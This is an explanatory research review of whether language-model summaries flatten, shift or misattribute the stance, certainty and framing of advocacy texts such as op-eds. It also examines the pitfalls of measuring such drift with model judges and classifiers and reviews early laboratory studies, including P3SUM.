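# Do language models flatten or shift the stance of advocacy texts they summarize?

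## What a summary can change in an argument

Large language models now write many of the summaries through which people first encounter a text, both in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini and in browsers such as Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge. Some of the texts people summarize this way are advocacy: op-eds, campaign briefs, speeches and other texts meant to win readers over to a position. A summary of such a text can report every fact correctly and still mislead the reader about what the advocate wants, how sure she is or how strongly she feels. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), an audit of three browsers, found that their summaries were broadly accurate but expressed softer partisan stances and less anger and fear than the original articles.

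### Why accuracy is not enough

Early summarization programs mostly copied sentences from the source. *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (2024) formalizes this method, called extractive summarization, as marking each sentence of a document with a 1 (keep) or a 0 (drop) and joining the kept sentences. Abstractive summarization produces new or rephrased sentences. *Review of Data-Driven Generative AI Models for Knowledge Extraction from Scientific Literature* (2024) considers this harder because the program has to handle long passages, compress them and write. A language model writes an abstractive summary word by word, with the source document as its input.

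An extractive summary can mislead by omitting something, such as a caveat, but whatever it keeps is in the author's own words. An abstractive summary can replace any of the author's words. "Demands" can become "calls for", "suggests" or "raises the question of", and someone who checks only the names, dates and figures will find nothing wrong.

*News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) gives an example from a 2002 news story that quoted at length campaign groups' views of an American climate plan. The summary "The NGOs criticized the US plan" is accurate, but it loses the strong condemnation that the journalist had chosen to quote word for word. A summary can also strengthen the tone. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compares two one-sentence summaries of a single BBC article that both fit the facts but leave the reader with different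 impressions. The human-written one reports a study's finding that South African shops had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat as burgers and sausages. The machine-written one omits the study and describes the country as facing "a growing scandal".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Speech Acts* distinguishes the content of an utterance from its force, which is what the speaker does with that content. "The door is shut", "Is the door shut?" and "Shut the door!" have the same content but different force. Force also comes in degrees. Requesting and insisting are both attempts to get someone to act, but insisting is stronger. An op-ed is usually a demand supported by reasons. A summary that keeps the content but omits the force will be accurate about the op-ed's topic but nearly useless as an account of the op-ed itself. A faithful summary should therefore keep the writer's intent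 and point of view as well as the facts, as *P3SUM* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) argues.

### Stance, strength, tone and framing

The concepts are easier to hold apart with a text on the table. Here is a paragraph from an invented op-ed:

> The council should ban betting advertisements on the city's buses and trams before the school year begins. The evidence is incomplete, but two surveys suggest that the advertisements may be drawing teenagers into gambling, at least in the districts with the most betting shops. Selling betting companies space on a child's ride to school is a disgrace, and every councillor who votes to renew the contract shares in it.

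The first sentence is a demand, the second a claim with a hedge (several hedges, in fact), the third a moral judgement.

*Stance* is the position a text takes for or against a proposal, person or group. Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, defines it as how an individual would answer a proposition. Asked whether the council should ban the advertisements, this author would say yes. A stance needs a target, and one paragraph can address several. This one supports the ban and opposes the betting companies, but takes no position on whether adults should gamble. Recognizing a stance can also depend on what the reader knows. Burnham mentions "come and take it", which expresses support for gun ownership among American conservatives but doesn't mention guns. A summarizer that paraphrases such a slogan literally loses the stance.

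*Evaluative tone* is the praise, blame, emotion and moral language a writer uses to judge a subject. It is a poor proxy for stance, though people often use it as one. "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", another of Burnham's examples, is cheerful in tone but against Trump. "The policy is harsh but necessary", from *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), is negative in tone but supportive in stance. The betting paragraph is angry in tone but in favour of something. *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media* (Aldayel and Magdy, 2019) compared tone and stance in posts on four topics and in a standard set of labelled tweets, and did not find them closely aligned.

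*Strength of claim* is how broad and certain a text's claims are, including their hedges and limits. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) treats certainty and breadth separately. Certainty rises from "sunscreen might prevent skin cancer" through "could" and "can" to "prevents". Breadth grows when a finding about fathers who discuss weight with their children is reported as a finding about parents. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) list the small words that largely determine how certain a claim sounds: hedges such as "may" and "could", verbs such as "suggest" and "appear", and source phrases such as "according to". They rightly separate expressed certainty from truth. Even if the advertisements really are drawing teenagers into gambling, a summary that drops the "may" would misreport the author, who did not commit herself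 to that claim.

Strength of claim is how confidently the author asserts something about the world, which can differ from how firmly she presses her demand. The op-ed is firm about the ban but tentative about the evidence, a sensible combination because people often want precautions before there is proof. A summary that gives both the same strength can weaken her demand or overstate her confidence in the evidence.

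*Framing* is the selection and wording that lead readers to see an issue in a particular way. The communication scholar Robert Entman, quoted in *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, defines it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient to promote a particular definition of the problem, account of its cause, moral evaluation or remedy. *Semantic-based Unsupervised Framing Analysis (SUFA)* (2025) distinguishes equivalency framing, which describes the same thing in different but logically equivalent words, such as a loss or a forgone gain, from emphasis framing, which stresses some information and omits the rest. Summaries inevitably involve emphasis because they have to leave out most of the text.

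A summary can change any one of these four properties while leaving the other three roughly as they were. Changing "may be drawing" to "are drawing" alters only the strength of the claim. Replacing "a disgrace" with "a mistake" makes the text less heated, but the author still wants the same ban, on the same evidence, to protect the same children. If a summary opens with the councillors and their votes and mentions the teenagers only in a subordinate clause, a piece about protecting children becomes one about politicians' complicity, with the same demand and the same anger. Stance is the hardest to change alone, but a sentence such as "Cutting the buses that take children to school, all for the sake of a ban, is a disgrace" opposes the ban while keeping the outrage and the focus on children.

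### Five summaries of one paragraph

A faithful summary of the op-ed might run:

> The author demands that the council ban betting advertisements from buses and trams before the school year starts, and calls the current contract a disgrace. She thinks the advertisements may be drawing teenagers into gambling, at least in some districts, though she admits her evidence is incomplete.

The summary leaves out the two surveys and the line about each councillor's share of the blame. Any summary drops something, and this one keeps the demand and its deadline, the hedge and the judgement.

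Next, a flattened one:

> The author raises concerns about betting advertisements on public transport, which may be linked to teenage gambling, and wants the council to act.

Flattening leaves a text on the same side but closer to neutral. The author is still recognizably against the advertisements, but the ban has become unspecified action and the disgrace has become a concern. Flattening is hard to catch because every weaker phrase here follows from the original. Someone who demands a ban does want the council to act, and someone who calls a thing a disgrace does have concerns about it. A common automatic accuracy check tests whether the source entails the summary, and a flattened summary can pass it.

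The third summary shifts toward one side:

> The author demands an end to gambling advertising across the city and accuses the betting companies of preying on children.

She asked for less than that, and she aimed her sharpest words at the councillors. This summary alone can't show whether the model exaggerates everyone's position or favours restrictions on gambling. To find out, we also need a summary of an op-ed from the other side. Suppose a second columnist writes that the council must keep the contract because the money pays for night buses, and the model turns him into someone who "shares the worries about young people but asks the council to consider the lost income". The first author's position has then become stronger and the second's weaker, so both have moved toward restricting gambling. This is a directional shift, which moves texts toward one side of an issue, whichever side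 they began on. If the summary had put the second columnist in favour of the ban, that would be a reversal, a change that puts the summary on the opposite side from its source.

In the fourth summary the hedge is missing:

> The author demands that the council ban betting advertisements from buses and trams before the school year, and calls the current contract a disgrace. She writes that two surveys show the advertisements are drawing the city's teenagers into gambling.

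The stance and tone are unchanged, but "suggest" has become "show", "may be drawing" has become "are drawing", and a claim about some districts now covers the whole city. A hurried reader may even prefer this version because it is crisper. But it harms the author, who chose her words carefully and now seems to overclaim. The error is realistic, since Belem and colleagues found in tests of paraphrasing and rewriting that most models raised the certainty of a text more often than they lowered it.

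The last one adds a rebuttal:

> The author demands that the council ban betting advertisements from buses and trams before the school year and calls the present contract a disgrace. However, the advertisements help pay for the buses, and no study has proved that they cause gambling.

The first sentence is faithful. The second makes a point about bus funding that appears nowhere in the op-ed, and since it names no speaker, a reader could easily take it for the author's own concession. The point may well be true, but that doesn't make it part of the author's argument. The author did admit to a gap in the evidence, and a summary should include that admission.

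*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for a related task, in which models revise paragraphs from academic papers. It separates limitations already in the given material from doubts the model adds, and it labels each original claim as kept, strengthened, weakened, scoped to the tested settings, retracted or dropped. These labels also fit summaries quite well. The faithful summary of the op-ed keeps the claim about teenagers, while the one without the hedge strengthens it. The study also shows that an added doubt can be justified. When two doctoral students checked one model's retractions against the full papers, most of the retractions corrected an overstatement. Such corrections can perhaps be defended as help in a revision, but they are harder to defend in a summary, whose reader wants to know what the author holds.

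### Attribution

A summary can report an author's stance without adopting it. "The author argues that the contract is a disgrace" tells the reader where the author stands on betting advertisements without taking a side. The attribution, "the author argues that", marks the claim as the author's own. Losing the attribution is a different failure from losing the stance. "The author discusses betting advertisements on public transport" is attributed but leaves out what the author thinks of them. Without attribution, "Betting advertisements on buses are a disgrace" makes one columnist's verdict look like common knowledge.

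Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) observed the second failure in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 news articles, court papers and academic papers about the proposed American ban on TikTok, and asked questions that a reporter might ask. Few of the errors were invented names or numbers. What they call attribution drift was more typical. For example, a senator's opinion from a hearing became an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers. Sometimes a model hedged with "is seen as" without saying who held the view. One person annotated the 40 answers, and the tools date from mid-2025, so the study shows that the error happens but is weak evidence of how often it happens now. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist for judging summaries that covers a similar error, in which a summary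 turns a claim by particular people into a broader consensus.

Attribution verbs can convey judgment. According to *Semantic-based Unsupervised Framing Analysis (SUFA)*, news reporters use verbs such as "accused" and "blamed" in ways that raise one person's worth and lower another's. In a summary, "the author points out" lends support to a claim, while "the author claims" casts doubt on it. "Argues" and "writes" are about the most neutral verbs English offers.

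### A formula for drift in stance

For stance alone, simple arithmetic can separate flattening from directional shift. Let x be the source's stance on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (for), and y the stance of the summary. Then

y = m·x + (1 − m)·ν

The formula comes from Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, a team in Oxford and Potsdam that devised it for posts on social networks. The number m, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the author's own stance keeps. The Greek letter ν (nu) is the neutral point, the position toward which the model pulls the texts it processes. With m = 1 the stance comes through untouched. With m = 0 every summary has the stance ν, whatever its source. Subtracting x from both sides gives

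y − x = (1 − m)·(ν − x)

so each text moves a fixed fraction of its distance from the neutral point, and a text that already sits at ν does not move at all.

Any m below 1 flattens stances toward the middle when ν is 0.5, and adds a directional shift when ν has any other value. The table shows both cases for m = 0.6, where each text moves 40% of the way to ν.

| Stance of the source (x) | Summary (y) with ν = 0.5 | Summary (y) with ν = 0.7 |
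|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (strong supporter) | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 (mild supporter) | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 (mild opponent) | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 (strong opponent) | 0.26 | 0.34 |

When the neutral point is in the middle, the strong supporter and the strong opponent each move 0.16 toward it. Putting it at 0.7 cuts the supporter's shift to 0.08 and raises the opponent's to 0.24, three times as much, because the opponent starts three times as far from 0.7. The distance between the two summaries is 0.48 in both columns, down from 0.8 between the sources. So the narrowing depends only on m, and ν determines how it is split between the two sides.

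With ν at 0.7, the mild supporter ends up more supportive than she started. The mild opponent ends at 0.52, just across the middle, and the model produces this reversal without a special rule for him. With ν at 0.5, neither the increase in support nor the reversal can happen as long as m is above 0.

One text is not enough to tell the two kinds of drift apart. If a supporter's text moves from 0.9 to 0.82 when summarized, the shift fits both m = 0.6 with ν = 0.7 and m = 0.8 with ν = 0.5. The opponent's text at 0.1 distinguishes the two cases, because the first pair of values moves it to 0.34 and the second to 0.18. An experimenter who summarizes op-eds from only one side can therefore mistake a tilted model for a mildly flattening one.

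The straight line is a simplification, and Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations with curves estimated from their data. A single number for stance also leaves out a lot. The op-ed without its hedge supports the ban as firmly as the faithful summary does, so its drift under this formula is zero.

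## How changes of stance are measured, and how the measures err

Calculating drift requires one number for the stance of the source and another for the stance of the summary. Recent studies usually get these from a model judge, a language model or trained classifier that labels the stance or tone of a text. If the label changes between source and summary, either the summary's stance has shifted or the judge has made a mistake, and the labels alone can't be used to tell which. Researchers developed most of the methods below for other tasks, such as sorting news by political leaning, so the methods often fit advocacy texts poorly.

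### Left, centre and right

The simplest test sorts the source and the summary into left, centre or right and counts how often the two labels differ. Liu and colleagues, who argued that summaries should keep a writer's point of view, coded the labels as −1, 0 and 1 and calculated two figures. With f(d) for the label of an article and f(s) for the label of its summary, these are

success rate = share of articles for which f(d) = f(s)

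stance distance = average of |f(d) − f(s)|

If seven summaries in ten keep their label, two move one step and one moves two steps, from left to right, the success rate is 0.7 and the stance distance is (2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / 10 = 0.4. Both figures ignore direction, so separating flattening from directional shift requires the full table of moves from each starting label to each final one.

Three labels are also too coarse for much advocacy. A religious conservative or a left-wing public-health campaigner could demand a ban on betting advertisements on buses. A classifier might well label both an op-ed making that demand and its flattened summary as centrist, and so record no change.

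Most of the errors involve the middle label, "neutral" or "centre". *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) uses "neutral" both for texts without any political content and for texts that take no evident side. The paper reports that its pair of language models found 86% of the neutral texts in a test, but that only 65% of the texts they labelled neutral were neutral. The test had 1,148 neutral texts, so the models applied the label roughly 1,520 times, about 530 of them wrongly. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) tried nine models as judges, and most of them also overused "centre". This overuse does little harm to a comparison as long as it affects sources and summaries equally.

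Researchers often test classifiers against labels that describe the publisher rather than the text. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, compared GPT-4's labels for 17,166 news articles with publisher-based labels. Two of their prompts name news organizations as clues. A model can therefore do well by recognizing the outlet, and a summary may remove the clues that identify it. Some texts labeled with a political leaning also have no political content. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) describes a large set of news articles with such labels, in which a second classifier flagged some texts as non-political. A manual check confirmed that most of the flagged texts were non-political.

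Another risk is using the same classifier both to guide a system and to grade it. Liu and colleagues built a summarizer that uses a classifier of political leaning at every step of writing, then measured its success with that classifier. They also asked people to check 150 of the summaries. These readers found the stance intact in 59%, compared with a success rate of 54% by the automatic measure. The two rates are close, but the readers and the classifier may still have disagreed about many individual summaries.

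### Model judges and rating scales

A rating scale can detect smaller changes. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, GPT-5.2 rated ideological bias from −2 (very left) to 2 (very right), and stance toward each American party as negative, neutral or positive. But the score a model gives depends partly on the scale. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models score the same texts on 16 scales, which differed in the number of points and in whether they allowed decimals or used negative numbers. The texts scored for political leaning were 1,700 sentences from American news. Changing one feature of the scale moved 13% to 15% of these sentences to a different third of the scale (left, centre or right). Detailed scoring instructions did not make the scores more consistent, though more reasoning effort helped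 slightly in the three open models. Jo and colleagues used smaller, faster models at their lowest reasoning settings, so the best current models may score more consistently.

A model's ratings also depend on how the prompt defines bias. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, asked 354 Americans and four language models to rate 300 news articles under varying definitions of the same kind of bias. The definitions of political bias concerned slant, coverage or framing. Switching among these moved the average human rating by at most 0.19 points on a six-point scale. It moved GPT-4o's average by up to 0.76 points, and the other three models' averages by between 0.37 and 0.50.

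*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) found more stability. It removed the definition of neutrality from the prompt and rescored a sample of encyclopedia articles; 86% of the ratings stayed identical and 94% kept their direction. The two results are compatible because a model without a definition presumably uses its ordinary notion of neutrality, which may be close to the definition that was removed, whereas a new definition changes what the model looks for. A judge can therefore be fairly consistent within one study while two studies that both measure "political bias" remain hard to compare.

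Agreement among judges is weak evidence that their scores are accurate, because they may share a bias. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested three model judges on a clearly left-leaning text, a clearly right-leaning text and a balanced one, with positive scores meaning left. The average scores were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5, respectively. The judges agreed closely, but all three scored the balanced text as left-leaning. This was only one text, and it may really have leaned slightly left. If the judges share a bias, however, averaging their scores won't remove it, and a summary that moved to true balance would appear to have moved left of center.

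Comparing model judges with human readers gives a better idea of the judges' accuracy. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the average score of three model judges with that of three human readers for 100 political responses by chatbots, on a seven-point scale. The correlation was 0.626, so the judges' scores account for about 39% of the variation in the human scores (0.626 squared). The study deliberately used the condition in which its judges agreed least. A correlation of that size is high enough for comparing large groups of summaries but too low to establish that any particular summary is flatter than its source.

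Some model judges also rate neutrality, which doesn't show whether a summary has changed the author's stance. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had a model grade summaries from 1 to 5 for political neutrality, according to whether they endorse partisan viewpoints, and left expert human evaluation to future work. A summary can earn a 5 whether it faithfully attributes the author's demand or drops it. For advocacy texts, it would be better to ask the judge about the source and the summary separately, using a question that names the target of the stance, such as "Does the author want the council to ban betting advertisements, and how firmly?"

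### Sentiment, emotion and embeddings

Sentiment labels record whether a text sounds positive, negative or neutral. They would probably register a change from "a disgrace" to "a concern", but they measure tone, which is a poor guide to stance. Some methods score single words. *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* (2025) compares news articles, expert summaries and machine summaries by scoring their words for pleasantness, emotional intensity and other qualities. In "desperately needed momentum", "desperately" gets 0.083 for pleasantness and "momentum" gets 0.66, while both score high for intensity. Such scores can show that summaries as a group use calmer words. They can't show which position a phrase supports, and they give "a disgrace" and "no disgrace" similar scores.

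Other classifiers judge the sentiment toward a particular person, which is closer to stance, but the person's name can affect the label. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences such as "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict". They measured how inconsistent each sentence's labels were by their entropy, which is zero when every name produces the same label and highest when positive, neutral and negative labels are equally common. All seven models were inconsistent in all six languages, and they gave right-wing and far-right politicians more negative labels. So if a summary replaces a right-wing senator's name with "the senator", the measured sentiment may improve even though the wording is no more favorable to the senator. Replacing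 real names with fictional ones before scoring reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Another method compares the embeddings of the source and the summary. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The similarity indicates roughly how much has changed, but not whether the change is in stance, tone or detail. "The council should ban the advertisements" and "The council should not ban the advertisements" share a topic and nearly all their words, so their embeddings may well be similar. To detect that a summary has dropped a reason or used it to support the other side, researchers need a method that tracks the argument, such as the argument graphs used in studies of debates.

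Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, produced versions of the same news article in which everyone was a man or everyone was a woman, had a program summarize them, and hid names and pronouns in the summaries. They then used embeddings to check whether each summary was more similar to summaries of same-gender versions than to those of the other gender. The score is 2 × (share of summaries for which it was) − 1, which is 0 at chance level and 1 if every summary is closer to its own group. This is a better use of embeddings because the score depends on whether the change of gender made a detectable difference to the summaries, rather than on their absolute similarity.

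### Swapping one name

Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, took 157,648 articles that mention Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, and 85,952 that mention Biden but not Trump. They replaced the name throughout each article, summarized both versions and compared what the summaries contained, adjusting the counts for length. Summaries from the three abstractive programs tested mentioned Trump less often than they mentioned other presidents in the same articles. The two versions of an article differ only in the name, so the name must have caused the difference, and few other methods can establish a cause this clearly.

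Swapping names in a text and comparing the summaries detects only unequal treatment, so a model that flattened every politician's speeches to the same degree would pass the test. A difference between the summaries also doesn't necessarily indicate hostility. Most of the programs tended to call Biden "Vice President" even in summaries of articles from 2021, which looks like outdated knowledge, and Zhou and Tan explicitly reject the reading that the summaries are "anti-Trump". The swap can also create nonsense, for instance by putting a new name after "US President". Elbouanani and colleagues avoided this by keeping only sentences in which any name would fit. For an op-ed, a researcher could change the author's party in the byline without changing the argument. If the summary of the "Conservative" version is milder than that of the "Labour" version, the party label has affected the summary.

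### Human annotation

Human coders can recognize irony and coded slogans and follow an argument over several pages. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) compared them with language models in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, using the framing of 3,314 American news articles from the 2022 mpox epidemic. The human coders consistently did better, and choosing a suitable model always required some human checking. But manual coding is slow and expensive, and coders need to know the subject. Kunjar and colleagues also warn that coders can become attached to their first impressions and read their own frames into the text.

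Human readers also disagree with one another. Wessel and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate how biased articles were, then measured agreement among those who rated the same article under the same definition of bias. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.56 for political bias and only 0.17 for bias in language. Trained annotators answering a narrower question, such as whether an author supports a ban, would probably agree more. Still, the gap between the two scores suggests that changes in evaluative tone are harder to establish than changes of side, and that a study of tone needs several readers per text.

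Annotators who check a model's labels should write down their own first, because their check loses much of its value if they have already read the model's reasons. Wang and colleagues had 124 people classify news articles before and after seeing GPT-4's label and explanation. The explanations made people more confident whether or not GPT-4's label matched the publisher's, and the odds of switching labels were about three times as high with a detailed explanation as with a brief one.

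### How random error imitates flattening

Even a fairly good judge can produce the appearance of flattening where there is none. The following numbers are invented and come from no study. Of 1,000 articles, 200 lean left, 600 are neutral and 200 lean right. The judge is right 80% of the time and errs by one step, so that a misread partisan article becomes neutral, and misread neutral articles split equally between left and right. A first reading gives these labels:

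| True leaning | Labelled left | Labelled neutral | Labelled right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 160 | 40 | 0 | 200 |
| Neutral | 60 | 480 | 60 | 600 |
| Right | 0 | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| All articles | 220 | 560 | 220 | 1,000 |

The judge now reads the same texts a second time, and its errors are independent of those it made the first time. Of the 220 articles it first labeled "left", 160 really lean left, and it now calls 20% of these (32) neutral. The other 60 are really neutral, and it calls 80% of these (48) neutral. So 80 of the 220 articles, or 36%, appear to have lost their slant, although the text has not changed. A study that used this judge on perfectly faithful summaries could therefore report that more than a third of left-leaning articles came out neutral.

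Selecting articles by the label a judge gave them also selects some that the judge mislabeled, and most of those mistakes don't recur on a second reading. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A more accurate judge reduces the effect, but even at 95% accuracy, about 12% of the articles labeled "left" would be labeled neutral the second time.

Random error can also make neutral articles seem to acquire a bias. On the second reading, the judge labels 160 (29%) of the 560 articles first labelled neutral as partisan. It mislabels 96 of the 480 that are truly neutral and correctly labels 64 of the 80 partisan ones it had missed. An equal number of articles change from partisan to neutral, so the totals are again 220, 560 and 220, whereas real flattening would increase the neutral total.

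Noise large enough to explain the reductions would therefore also make many neutral articles appear to gain a bias when summarized. In the browser audit, only 2.6% of neutral articles received summaries with an ideological bias. By the same arithmetic, errors rare enough to produce that figure would create only about 4% false flattening. Independent random errors of the size in the table can't explain such a result.

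### Why short texts are a problem

The calculation assumes that the judge labels short texts as accurately as long ones. Suppose instead that it labels every full article correctly, but labels 30% of partisan summaries neutral. Even if the summaries of the same 1,000 articles were all faithful, 120 of the 400 partisan articles would be counted as flattened, and none of the 600 neutral ones as having gained a bias. The neutral total would rise from 600 to 720. We would expect the same results from a summarizer that really flattens stance, so a low rate of introduced bias does not rule out this kind of error.

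A judge may rate a summary as closer to the centre than its source just because the summary is shorter. A long op-ed may contain a dozen loaded phrases, and its summary has room for one or two. If the judge chooses "centre" unless it finds evidence of bias, it has less evidence to find in the summary. The prompt in the browser audit makes "center" the label for reports without ideological bias and reserves the ends of the scale for bias that is "pervasive and central to the framing".

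The same prompt tells the judge to disregard views that a text's author merely quotes, paraphrases or describes. That makes sense for news, where reporters quote people they disagree with, but a faithful summary of an op-ed is entirely a paraphrase of someone else's views. The sentence "The author calls the contract a disgrace" keeps the op-ed writer's judgement and attributes it properly, yet a judge that follows the instruction should rate it neutral. Careful attribution in summaries of advocacy texts could therefore be measured as flattening.

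Length can also have the opposite effect. *KnowBias* (2019) trained a classifier on tweets by politicians and media personalities. The classifier was 83% accurate on other tweets but gave inaccurate and inconsistent results on long articles, apparently because articles mix opinion with so much neutral material. A companion paper, also called *KnowBias* (2019), tested this by adding one to five random neutral sentences to each tweet. If neutral background dilutes a text's slant, a summary that cuts the background could look more partisan than its source. These classifiers were far weaker than current language models, so the results show that this effect is possible but not how large it is.

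Results on human-written summaries suggest how badly a classifier can misread short texts. Liu and colleagues applied theirs to the reference summaries in two standard news collections. It found that the leaning had changed in 57% of the summaries in one collection and 61% in the other, XSum, where each summary is a single sentence. By its labels, 38% of the XSum summaries moved all the way from left to right. Liu and colleagues conclude that human summaries also distort the author's stance, and some surely do. But I find it hard to believe that so many one-sentence summaries reverse their articles, and I think it more likely that the classifier is unreliable on single sentences. The six summarizing programs they tested changed the label in 55% to 62% of cases, which would have looked much more alarming without the similar figures for human summaries.

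### The controls a sound study needs

The easiest control is to score the unchanged sources again and count how many labels change. The second scoring needs to differ from the first in some way, because a judge set to give its most probable answer may repeat its mistakes when given the same input. Jo and colleagues recommend checking the main findings on at least one other scale, and a reworded prompt would serve the same purpose. This control shows how unstable the scores are, but it doesn't test whether length affects them, because the texts stay long.

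Researchers can test whether length affects the stance score by cutting sentences from the source until it is as short as the summary, then giving this extract to the same judge. Every remaining word is the author's, so if the extract scores as more neutral than the full text, either the judge needs more text to detect the stance or the selected sentences happen to be mild. Several random extracts are better than the opening paragraph, which in an op-ed is often an anecdote.

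Steen and Markert used two controls when measuring gender bias in summaries: three random sentences from an article, and its first three sentences. Neither method can amplify the article's bias. On a measure that counts equal mention of men and women as unbiased and gives it the ideal score of 0, the random sentences scored 0.15 and the first three scored 0.12 for one news collection. A program that Steen and Markert had designed to be sexist scored 0.02, apparently the fairest of all. When they instead compared the summaries with the balance of men and women in the articles, the two controls fell to 0.02 and 0, and the sexist program rose to 0.10.

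Extracts keep the author's own voice, so they don't test how the judge treats attribution. Testing that requires human summaries of the same length, written in the third person by people asked to preserve the stance. People can also flatten a text, so ideally the op-ed's author would approve the summary before the judge scores it.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a judge rates as neutral 35% of a model's summaries of partisan op-eds, 8% of the re-scored sources, 20% of the extracts and 22% of the approved human summaries. The model's rate of flattening is then about 13 percentage points higher than a careful person's. If the figure for the human summaries were 34%, the difference would be only about 1 point.

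All these comparisons should cover op-eds from both sides, because a judge may miss left-wing and right-wing cues at different rates in short texts, which would make summaries appear to shift in one direction even if they didn't. The human check of the judge should also report its accuracy on articles and summaries separately. The browser audit pooled the two when it checked political labels, so its figure doesn't show whether the judge was much more accurate on one than the other.

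## Laboratory tests on political articles

In a laboratory test, researchers give a model an article and a prompt they wrote, then score the summary. Most of these tests use news rather than op-eds because large news collections are already labelled for political leaning. In 2023, summaries seemed to jump both left and right, but by 2026 they seemed to drift to the centre. The models improved in that time, but researchers also changed the judges, prompts and comparisons, any of which can alter the results.

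### The first alarm and its remedy

In 2023 Liu and colleagues had six programs summarize 500 news articles. The programs included specialized summarizers, such as BRIO and PEGASUS, and general models, such as ChatGPT. A classifier gave more than half of the summaries a different political label from their articles, and about a quarter moved to the partisan extremes.

The labels of human-written reference summaries changed about as often, and in odd directions. In the CNN/DailyMail collection, 34% of the human summaries moved left and 23% moved right. In XSum, which consists of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, 9% moved left and 52% moved right. The classifier may misread such short texts. For example, BRIO summarized a centrist article about the 2020 American election as "Biden must confront the pandemic, rebuild the economy and address climate change", which the classifier labelled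 right-wing. Liu and colleagues attribute the label to the sentence's emphasis on the challenges awaiting the new administration, but few American readers would consider a call to address climate change conservative.

Liu and colleagues accepted the labels and designed their classifier-guided summarizer, P3SUM, to keep them from changing. An ordinary language model writes one word at a time, so a classifier guiding it would have only unfinished text to classify. P3SUM uses a diffusion model, which drafts the whole summary at once and revises it over many rounds. For each position in the summary, the draft holds a score for every word in the vocabulary. These scores start as random noise. In each round, the model estimates the finished summary from the article and the noisy scores. It was trained to do this by restoring reference summaries to which the researchers had added noise.

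The classifier then steers the draft. Suppose it has labelled the article as left. It calculates how probable that label is for the current draft, and from this calculation the program derives a gradient, the direction in which to change the word scores so that the probability rises fastest. The program moves the scores a little way in that direction:

steered draft = draft + λ × gradient of the classifier's score for the article's label

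The number λ (lambda) sets the size of the move. The program then pushes the scores towards definite words, adds back a smaller amount of noise and begins another round. After 1,000 rounds, it picks the highest-scoring word for each position. The target in every round is one of three labels, so P3SUM has no information about what the author demands or how strongly.

P3SUM kept the article's political label in 54% to 55% of summaries across three news collections. The other programs did so in 25% to just under 54%, although some were hundreds of times larger. The paper's headline improvement of 13.7% is relative. It comes from CNN/DailyMail, where P3SUM scored 55.3% and the next-best program 48.7%, a gap of less than seven points. The gap was under two points on the other two collections. The same classifier steered P3SUM's summaries and graded them. Without the steering, P3SUM's scores fell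 to 34%, 40% and 52%, which suggests that much of its performance comes from that classifier.

Most people who want a faithful summary can only ask the model for one. Liu and colleagues also tested adding an instruction to preserve the stance. The table gives the success rates of the three large language models in this part of the study, first without the instruction and then with it.

| Program | POLITICS collection | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
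|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (7 billion parameters) | 52.0% → 53.5% | 42.7% → 48.1% | 53.2% → 46.0% |
| Falcon (40 billion) | 41.5% → 39.6% | 40.8% → 46.6% | 31.6% → 37.6% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 42.0% → 40.2% | 43.4% → 43.4% | 43.0% → 51.5% |
| P3SUM (125 million), steered | 54.4% | 55.3% | 54.8% |

The instruction raised success in five of the nine cases and lowered it in four, once by only 0.02 points. Average success rose from 43% to 45%. The instruction helped the three specialised summarizers in three of nine cases, which is unsurprising because they weren't trained to follow such requests. Liu and colleagues suspect that language models have a poor grasp of what preserving a political opinion means. That may have been true of models from 2023, but current models follow instructions far better, so these figures are weak evidence of whether the instruction works now.

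### Is the default summary a Democratic one?

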